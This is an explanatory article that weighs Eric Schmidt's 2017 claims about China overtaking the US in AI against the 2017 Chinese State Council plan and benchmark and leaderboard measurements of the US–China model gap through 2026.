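# Eric Schmidt's 2017–2021 predictions that China would overtake the United States in AI

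## What Schmidt said in November 2017

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google and later executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. In November 2017 he told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in artificial intelligence by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industries of AI by 2030. He presented this as a summary of a plan that the Chinese government had published that July, but several news outlets reported it as his own forecast. When an audience member asked him for a forecast, he gave a more cautious one. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US commission that warned in March 2021 that China could take the lead within a decade.

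The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defence policy, hosted the conference on 1 November 2017. The programme, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), lists Schmidt as executive chairman of Alphabet and chair of the Defense Innovation Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the Pentagon on adopting new technology. He spoke in a personal capacity to an audience of officials, executives and researchers.

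### The three dates and the plan behind them

Paul Scharre, who ran CNAS's technology programme and interviewed Schmidt on stage, asked how the United States compared with China in AI talent and innovation. Schmidt answered that China had announced its AI strategy a month earlier, that he had read it, and that it was simple. China had actually announced it more than three months earlier. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt then said, "By 2020 they will have caught up," and "By 2025 they will be better than us." His prediction for 2030 was that "they will dominate the industries of AI".

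He continued, "Just stop for a second. That's, the [Chinese] government said that." The transcribers, who edited the text for clarity, added the bracketed word. *Google Exec*, a Military.com report, quotes the remark as "The government said that", but in context Schmidt can only have meant the Chinese government.

The strategy was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, released on 20 July 2017. The plan has goals for the same three years. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

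| Year | Schmidt's words | Technology goal in the 2017 plan | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "caught up" | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | "better than us" | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
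| 2030 | "dominate the industries of AI" | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Schmidt's summary of the 2020 goal is close. China Justice Observer (2017), a website on Chinese law, translated the goal as to "keep pace with the world's advanced level", and "caught up" is a fair paraphrase of either version. But the State Council also wrote that China's AI industry would enter "the first echelon internationally", which a country can do while another country leads.

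Schmidt's prediction for 2025 went well beyond the plan, in which the State Council aimed to lead in only some technologies and applications. The Chinese original, China's State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), contains the same limit in the word 部分, meaning "some" or "part of". This was a modest goal, because elsewhere in the plan the State Council described China as already leading the world in voice and visual recognition. By its own account, then, China already led in "some technologies" in 2017. Schmidt's "better than us" covers the whole field and compares China with the United States, which none of the three goals mentions.

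The 2030 goal is closer to Schmidt's version. In the Chinese text, the theories, technologies and applications are to be world-leading "overall" (总体), a word that DigiChina's translators left out, and one of the sub-goals is to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". "Dominate" is still a strong word for this. The phrase translated as "primary AI innovation center" could also be translated as "a major AI innovation centre", because 主要 can also mean "major" and Chinese has no articles. Schmidt seems to have known how loose the wording was. In a later interview with CBS News, he said China's objective was to lead the world "and indeed dominate in some translations".

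The industry targets, by contrast, are sums of money, not shares of a world market. The first, 150 billion yuan, was about $22 billion at the July 2017 exchange rate. China could meet all of them and still have a smaller AI industry than the United States.

The people who translated the plan did not read it as a timetable either. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) called it typically aspirational for a central government document and compared it to a Santa's list, with many objectives and little about how to reach them. But they also wrote that officials had spent real political capital on the text and that considerable resources would follow. One of the four, Elsa Kania, thought China might surpass the United States in the process. The State Council acknowledged gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and a supply of top researchers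 far short of demand. Schmidt mentioned none of these reservations on stage.

### The five-year forecast

Later in the session, an audience member listed reasons to think the American position was slipping: China's capacity to spend, Chinese students choosing other countries, and proposed cuts to US science funding. The questioner then asked how likely it was that the United States would still be a dominant AI player compared with China in five years.

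Schmidt's answer was the only dated forecast that day that was clearly his own. He assumed "that our lead will continue over the next five years" while China gained ground very fast. He said that in five years the two countries would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He considered China's rate of improvement impressive but found it "hard to see how China would have passed us in that period".

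Two news reports give slightly different versions. In Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, the US lead continues for five years "and then" China catches up, which puts the catching up after the five years. Military Times (2017) reported that Schmidt predicted parity "sometime in the next five years", which allows an earlier date and omits "possibly". The transcript's version best fits the sentence that followed it, about being level in five years.

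If the three dates were also Schmidt's own view, he contradicted himself, because China could not both draw level by 2020 and trail until about November 2022. Only the first date conflicts with the five-year forecast, however. The forecast ends in late 2022, so it is compatible with China being ahead by 2025, though China would have little more than two years to go from "possibly" level to "better".

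### Whose prediction was it?

Most of the press attributed the timeline to Schmidt. Defense One's headline presented the 2025 overtaking as Schmidt's statement, although the article later tied the dates to China's plan and also quoted the five-year forecast. Military.com's opening reported that Schmidt had said China would surpass the United States in seven years "if America doesn't change its mindset". Defense Daily's *China Plans To Dominate Artificial Intelligence By 2030, Alphabet Chief Says* referred to a plan in its headline but opened with a forecast of what would happen without serious investment in AI. Military Times was the most careful, writing that Schmidt was "describing the plan" and giving the forecast separately, though it wrongly called Schmidt Alphabet's chief executive. *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017), by the Pentagon's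 own reporter, led with the need for the Defense Department to invest.

Journalists had some grounds for treating Schmidt's remarks as a prediction. Scharre had asked for Schmidt's own "sense" of the two countries, and Schmidt replied with the three dates in the plain future tense. He then more or less vouched for them, saying, "Trust me, these Chinese people are good." He pointed to Chinese success in programming contests and to the Chinese computer scientists who had gone to Wuzhen that spring to watch AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the world's top player. He also named the Chinese company Baidu as one of the three companies leading in AI. During the audience's questions, Geoff Odlum of the State Department told him, "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020". That was stronger than anything Schmidt had said, but he didn't correct it and agreed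 that it concerned him.

He also needed the dates to be believable because he used them to open an argument that the United States faced another Sputnik moment. He wanted the country to respond with a national AI strategy, more money for basic research, and visas for people such as Iran's computer scientists, whom it was then keeping out. Fortune (2020) wrote that Schmidt, an investor in AI start-ups with a large holding in Alphabet, appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about federal funding. Someone making that case has little reason to correct a listener who takes the alarming version literally.

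Still, there is better evidence that Schmidt was summarising a rival's plan. He introduced the dates as coming from a document he had read and immediately credited them to the Chinese government. When asked directly for a forecast, he gave a different one, saying that there was "every reason to think" America could go on leading and that if anyone invented general intelligence it would be DeepMind, in London. The Next Web (2020) reported that in February 2020, the first of the years he had cited, he was urging Washington to act so that the United States could keep its lead. In the CBS News interview, he again gave China's stated objective first and then, separately, what he called a personal opinion about when China would catch up.

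Schmidt was paraphrasing Beijing's plan rather than making his own forecast of a Chinese lead by 2025, but he exaggerated it. The phrase "better than us" was his, and it was more frightening than the plan's wording. A month later, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary on Schmidt's speech, repeated the exaggeration by stating that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

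### How the claims can be scored

The five-year forecast is the easier one to check. A clear Chinese lead by November 2022, or parity well before then, would have refuted it. A continuing American lead would not have refuted it, because Schmidt qualified it with "possibly".

Schmidt's three dates are hard to test because he never defined "caught up", "better" or "dominate". Creemers and colleagues had pointed out in August 2017 that many AI applications depend on data from one language or one country, so a Chinese company could lead the world in processing Chinese and be unable to market the same service in other languages. The field has also changed since Schmidt spoke. In 2017 he described the systems of the day as "very good at imprecise pattern matching", and the State Council's examples of Chinese strength were recognising speech and images. General-purpose language models, which now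 dominate any comparison between the two countries, came later. Military.com and Defense Daily also presented the dates as what would happen unless America acted. If Schmidt meant them that way, America could have acted and stayed ahead without proving him wrong.

The most direct test of "better" is to compare each country's best model on a given date, either on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) or by asking people to vote between two models' answers. This shows which country is ahead on those tests on that date, but it gives little evidence about skills the tests leave out and none about models that companies have built but not released.

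Lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. A gap in months is easier to interpret than a gap in scores, and repeated measurements show whether it is closing. But a country that stays only three months behind for ten years has never been ahead in that time.

In November 2017, Schmidt named skilled people and data as competitive advantages in AI but left out compute, the processing power available for training and running models. Compute helps indicate who can train the next large model and serve it to many users, though not how much a clever laboratory can do with fewer chips. When Scharre asked about restricting exports, Schmidt doubted that it would work, because in AI "there isn't a fissile material that you can sort of constrain". The State Council had listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, and from October 2022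 the United States restricted their sale to China.

Adoption and industry measures come closest to showing what it would mean to "dominate the industries of AI". They cover how many people and firms use AI, whose models they use, and who earns the money. Chinese planners have set such targets from the start. The 2017 plan included figures in yuan, and a three-year action plan that December, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*, added its own metrics. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal of over 70% adoption of new AI applications by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. High adoption does not prove technical superiority, since a cheap model that is good enough can spread faster than the best one. Widely used models can also earn little revenue, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and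 run without paying the developer.

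## Had China caught up by 2020, or by 2022?

China had not caught up with the United States in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, by the end of 2020 or by November 2022. But it was probably already ahead in face recognition and electronic payments. Schmidt's prediction that China would catch up by 2020 therefore looks right or wrong depending on the field. His five-year forecast, that the US lead would last until about late 2022 and the two countries would then "possibly" be level, looks more accurate.

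### The position at the end of 2020

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It could attempt many tasks when given a few examples of each, without retraining.

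The first large Chinese model of this type, CPM, came out on 1 December 2020. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveys 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, and CPM is the earliest. Tsinghua University developed it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute with government sponsors. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was 67 times its size.

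The gap in compute was about as wide. CPM's developers trained it on 64 Nvidia V100 chips for two weeks. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Chinese search company Baidu, estimated that training GPT-3 would take 2,048 of the same chips 28 days, which is 64 times as many chip-days. In language models, then, China was still far from catching up in 2020.

### Bigger models, but not better ones

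Chinese laboratories passed GPT-3's parameter count within a year. Matching its test scores took more than two.

| Model | Main developers | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Published comparison with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | Task scores cover only two much smaller versions |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | June 2021 | 12 | 1.75 trillion | No paper clearly describes the full model |
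| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 19 | 260 billion | 22.8 v 14.8 on one set of Chinese questions |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion | 44.8 v 43.9 and 80.2 v 76.2 on two English tests |

PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but had much less training. Ding and Xiao report that Huawei's team stopped after 40 billion tokens (pieces of text), whereas GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. They put PanGu-α's training compute at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, against about 3,650 for GPT-3. (One petaFLOP/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) In *PanGu-α*, the developers, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), noted that the model's prediction error was still falling when training ended and called the model under-trained. They ran their task tests on smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, and compared the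 2.6-billion version with CPM. The first model in Ding and Xiao's survey to exceed GPT-3's training compute was Yuan 1.0, which the server maker Inspur released in October 2021.

Wu Dao 2.0 drew the most attention abroad. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described it as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more" and stressed that it had ten times as many parameters. Comparing the two models' parameter counts is misleading. GPT-3 is a dense model, in which every parameter helps process every piece of text. Wu Dao 2.0 used a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the network into separate parts and sends each input through only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation.

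Alibaba showed how little computing a model with trillions of parameters could need. In October 2021 it announced a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, which it had trained on 512 V100 chips in ten days, less than a tenth of the chip-days in Baidu's estimate for GPT-3. Sun and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that, as far as they knew, no such sparse model had yet outperformed dense ones. Google had built a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters before Wu Dao 2.0 appeared, so China was not the first to reach a trillion.

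Ding and Xiao also pointed out that Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, although journalists had written about it as a single system. They doubted that its benchmark results were comparable with GPT-3's, because the two teams may have worded their prompts differently. Tsinghua University presented the developers' side in a research feature. It linked the 1.75 trillion parameters to Wen Hui, one of the models in the family, and said Wen Hui could write poetry at a near-human level.

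ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat GPT-3 in a direct comparison, but the questions were in Chinese, and GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English. Baidu's earlier ERNIE 3.0, with only 10 billion parameters, also beat GPT-3 on the same questions, scoring 18.3. Titan's win looks more like an advantage in Chinese than in general capability.

GLM-130B is the best evidence of a Chinese model matching GPT-3, because its developers tested it in English. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported in *GLM-130B* that the model led GPT-3 by less than one point on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and by four points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. GLM-130B also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model twice its size, on all twelve Chinese datasets they tried.

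By then GPT-3 was no longer the most advanced American model. Google had announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Zeng, Liu and colleagues compared GLM-130B with both models on 24 varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench. With one worked example per task, GLM-130B scored 14.9, GPT-3 11.3 and PaLM 37.8. With no examples, GLM-130B came first, scoring 13.3 to PaLM's 8.1. Its developers attributed this partly to the practice tasks they had mixed into GLM-130B's training. They had access to their computing cluster for only 60 days, and the model's MMLU score was still rising when they had to stop training.

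### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the lag

The five-year forecast ran out on 1 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Baidu unveiled its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, about three and a half months later, in mid-March 2023. The gap between launches is weak evidence of whether the two were equally good. But The Nation's *China's Race to Become an AI Superpower* reported that China's science and technology minister, Wang Zhigang, acknowledged that March that "China must wait" for results comparable to ChatGPT's. His admission is credible because a minister had every reason to be more optimistic if the facts allowed it.

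A better measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released in November 2023, scores 117.3, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scores 116.6. That suggests a lag of about 11 months, but the estimate is rough. The margins of error on both scores span more than ten points, and Epoch AI scored later versions of GPT-3.5 rather than the original. If the original was weaker, a Chinese model may have matched it sooner.

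OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, in the same week as Ernie Bot's launch. Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model at GPT-4's level to May 2024, a lag of 14 months. The model was apparently DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scores 125.5 to GPT-4's 125.8. (Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal.)

These results postdate the forecast but bear on it, because if the two countries had been level in late 2022, Chinese developers would hardly have needed until late 2023 to match a model that OpenAI had already released to the public.

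### Where China was level or ahead

In 2020, China did better in other areas of AI than in language models, which were a fairly small part of what Schmidt and the State Council had discussed in 2017.

In the opening letter of NSCAI's *Final Report* (March 2021), Schmidt and the commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". That is close to "caught up", at least in the areas they had in mind, but the letter doesn't name those areas.

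Schmidt was more specific in interviews, where he put the United States ahead overall. "My concern is actually that we are ahead but that they are catching up," he said, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* summarised the commission's view of the American lead as "just a few years". So two months after the end of 2020, Schmidt did not think that China had caught up across the field, though he also told Axios that it was five years ahead in e-commerce systems and electronic payments.

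Axios also listed facial recognition as an area where China led, but gave no test results. The claim is plausible, since the State Council had described China as a world leader in visual recognition in 2017. But it is weak evidence that China caught up after 2017, because China may already have been ahead in this area by then.

China had caught up on some measures of research output but not others. Stanford University's AI Index for 2021 showed that China overtook the United States in citations of AI journal papers in 2020. The United States still had many more conference papers, which also received more citations, and AI researchers usually publish their most important work at conferences.

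Chinese teams also reported some leading results on particular benchmarks. Ding and Xiao note that the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record in 2021 on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. In image generation, BAAI's CogView (May 2021) and Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG (December 2021) both did better than OpenAI's DALL-E in their developers' own comparisons. Both image teams had to translate captions for these comparisons, and developers tend to choose tests that suit their models, but the results suggest that China was competitive. NÜWA, which set records on eight image and video tasks, is harder to assign to a country because Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia built it with Peking University.

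### The case that Chinese strength was overstated

Some China specialists thought that even "peer" was too generous. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, had argued since at least 2019 that outsiders exaggerated the country's abilities (Vanian 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). In 2023 he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao responded to the claim that regulating AI in the United States would let China surge ahead. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023), they wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and still depended largely on American research and technology, and that Chinese developers faced much tighter regulation at home.

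Ding and Xiao's survey, published two months earlier, described the best Chinese models as "not far behind" the Western state of the art, which sounds more favourable to China. Both statements can be true, but the survey's judgement rested partly on parameter counts, which Wu Dao 2.0 had shown to be a poor guide, and all the models it covered predated GPT-4. Epoch AI's later figure of 14 months fits the more sceptical account better.

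The survey also supports the point about dependence, since only three of the 26 teams said they had trained their models without Nvidia chips. Some teams had too little compute of any kind. Alibaba, for example, planned to train one model, PLUG, for 120 days but cut that to 35.

Ding also raised a broader objection in testimony to a US Senate committee. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to diffuse new technology, meaning to spread it through its economy. Ding argued that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" on the second measure. This counts against treating research papers or a record-breaking model as proof of parity. It counts less against Schmidt's example of electronic payments, where China's strength was widespread use.

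### Verdicts by field

| Field | "Caught up" by 2020? | Level by November 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | No. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion | No. GLM-130B had only just passed GPT-3, and PaLM was well ahead with one example per task |
| Image generation | Too early to compare. DALL-E and CogView both date from 2021 | Possibly, on Chinese developers' own tests from 2021 |
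| Face recognition | Probably ahead, and probably since before 2017 | Probably, though the evidence is from 2021 |
| Electronic payments and e-commerce | Ahead, according to Schmidt | Very likely, given the five-year lead Schmidt described in 2021 |
| Research papers | Ahead in journal citations, behind in conference papers | Still mixed |

The prediction that China would catch up by 2020 was wrong for AI as a whole. It can be defended only if the test is recognition, payments or journal citations. Someone in 2020 could reasonably have chosen one of those tests, because they were prominent uses and measures of AI at the time, but the choice became much harder to justify after ChatGPT.

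The five-year forecast was nearly right. In November 2022 the United States still led in large language models, the technology that turned out to matter most. Judging by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, China was then about a year behind, not level as Schmidt had suggested it might be. Whether the forecast was right also depends less on the choice of field, because Schmidt was asked whether the United States would still be a dominant player, and a Chinese lead in payments or face recognition did not prevent that.

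## Was China better by 2025?

At the end of 2025, China's best language models were about eight months behind America's on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In February 2025 they had almost matched America's in a ranking based on people's votes, and from that summer Chinese companies made the best models that anyone could download. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and none puts China ahead overall.

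### The best models of 2025

Epoch AI found that every model to reach the top of the ECI since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag was never shorter than four months, and the longest was the 14 months Chinese developers took to match GPT-4.

To get these figures, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score on each day and counted the time since the leading American model last scored that low. These are its scores for the main models of April to December 2025:

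| Model | Developer | Released | ECI score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI (US) | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
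| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |

On 31 December the best Chinese score was still 145.3. OpenAI had passed that level on 16 April with o3, so China was eight and a half months behind. By the end of the year, Google had raised the best American score to 154.0.

The error ranges of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max overlap slightly, so the American lead is not quite certain from those two models alone. But the ranges of the other three Chinese models all end below 149, well short of where Gemini 3 Pro's begins. The length of the lag is less certain than its existence, because o3's range overlaps with those of all four Chinese models. In the scores that Epoch AI (2026) published with a later analysis of open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 rises to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. Epoch AI counts these two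 scores as equal, so by those scores China matched o3 in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of these models, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. The gap was small on exam questions and much larger in some kinds of practical work. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 91.8% for GPT-5, which was three months older. On graduate-level science questions it scored 83.8% to GPT-5's 86.9%, and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

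### Why voters saw almost no gap

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". The evidence comes mainly from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In February it had an Arena score of 1,400, five points below the top American model, OpenAI's o1. By March 2026 the American lead had grown to 39 points, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464.

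Stanford HAI expressed that 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7%, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would turn the same lead into 8% without changing any votes. On a chess-style scale, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A model that leads by d points has an expected vote share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Leaving ties aside, a 39-point lead gives 56%, and the five-point lead of February 2025 gives less than 51%.

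The top American score rose by 98 points in the 13 months from February 2025 to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress. This estimate assumes steady improvement, but it removes much of the conflict between "effectively closed" and Epoch AI's seven months. A gap of several months can look very small when people compare two good answers side by side.

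Arena and benchmark results still differ somewhat, for at least two reasons. First, both models can answer many of the questions people ask a chatbot well, and few voters can check a long proof or a large program, while benchmarks include problems hard enough to separate the leaders. Second, developers can tune a model to please Arena's voters. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), who argued that companies can test variants privately and that extra Arena-style data raises a model's results on Arena-style tests. The practice isn't particularly Chinese, since the company Stanford HAI mentions in connection with it is Meta, which disputed the accusation.

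Hard problems with checkable answers are the more relevant evidence for a claim about which country is "better", but benchmarks have faults too. Models may have been trained on the questions, and reviewers found that up to 42% of the questions in one widely used mathematics test were invalid.

The best evidence for Schmidt's 2025 date nevertheless comes from Arena. Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. It also wrote that DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems, but the scores it published for February 2025 put DeepSeek's R1 just behind them. Even if China did take the lead, that lead was brief and very small.

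### From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K3

The lag shortened in early 2026, at least on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, a level American developers had passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. But when K2.6 came out, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month and gave a less favorable estimate, placing it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

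The method, called item response theory, comes from exam design. Each model has an ability θ, like a student, and each task has a difficulty δ, like an exam question. The model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, a difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

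Outsiders can't check all of this. PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own test and CAISI has not published it. The abstract reasoning puzzles come from a set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private. These were two of DeepSeek's three weakest results relative to GPT-5.5:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% |
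| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 71% |
| The other six benchmarks | 74–97% | 79–100% |

DeepSeek was within seven points on each of the other six benchmarks. The three poor results make up about half of CAISI's weighting, so the eight-month gap depends heavily on them. One of the three, the hacking score, was an estimate based on part of the test. DeepSeek's own report featured none of these three benchmarks. CAISI calculated that the model would be only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

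CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, which is one more reason to want its secret tests published. But secrecy also makes the tests useful, because developers can't train models on questions they have never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it had the results, whereas DeepSeek was free to pick its own. The eight-month estimate is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, and the two-month estimate to performance on the standard tests that every laboratory practises for.

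The same split appeared in July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also took first place in WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that the models have built. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out how far behind it was on two indexes:

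- about 1.5 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a model-testing firm, where Kimi K3 came third;
- 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, using a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the first published results.

scaling01 blamed the difference on what goes into each index. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job over many steps, and to short coding problems. Laboratories can train for both fairly directly. It also takes no account of how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results, along with how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, so a poor showing on very hard problems costs more. Kimi K3 had one of those on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

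These lags measure how old each American model was when a Chinese model matched it. China may take longer to match today's best American model. Based on the trend in July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to need 11 months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April for a limited group of users.

In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

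### The autumn of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, reports that China's AI gap with the US averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, when GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, topped a ranking for agentic coding. It was about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

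That is a real improvement, but it is easy to read too much into the figure, because two models that both approach full marks on a 100-point test will converge even if one always gets there six months after the other. The Chinese specialists quoted in the same article in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, did not claim a lead either. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using software tools.

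Western estimates of the U.S. lead that month were a little longer. Volz and Metz (2026) wrote in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

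The American companies then released new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second in the world. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure predates both. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed cited export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. This was a warning about the future, so it doesn't contradict the shorter lags measured earlier in the year.

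Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, took a different view of China's strength, contrasting three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. The releases of 2026 fit that description, with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba all near the top at some point in the year. China therefore no longer depends on one company to keep up, though having many strong challengers does not mean having the best model.

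All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspected that American laboratories were holding back their strongest systems because the legal rules were uncertain. If so, the public rankings understate the American lead. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't compare them with the American ones.

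### Schmidt's own estimates

Schmidt kept estimating the gap long after 2017, and his estimates varied more than the measurements did. In an undated Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he said the United States was "two or three years" ahead and called that "an eternity".

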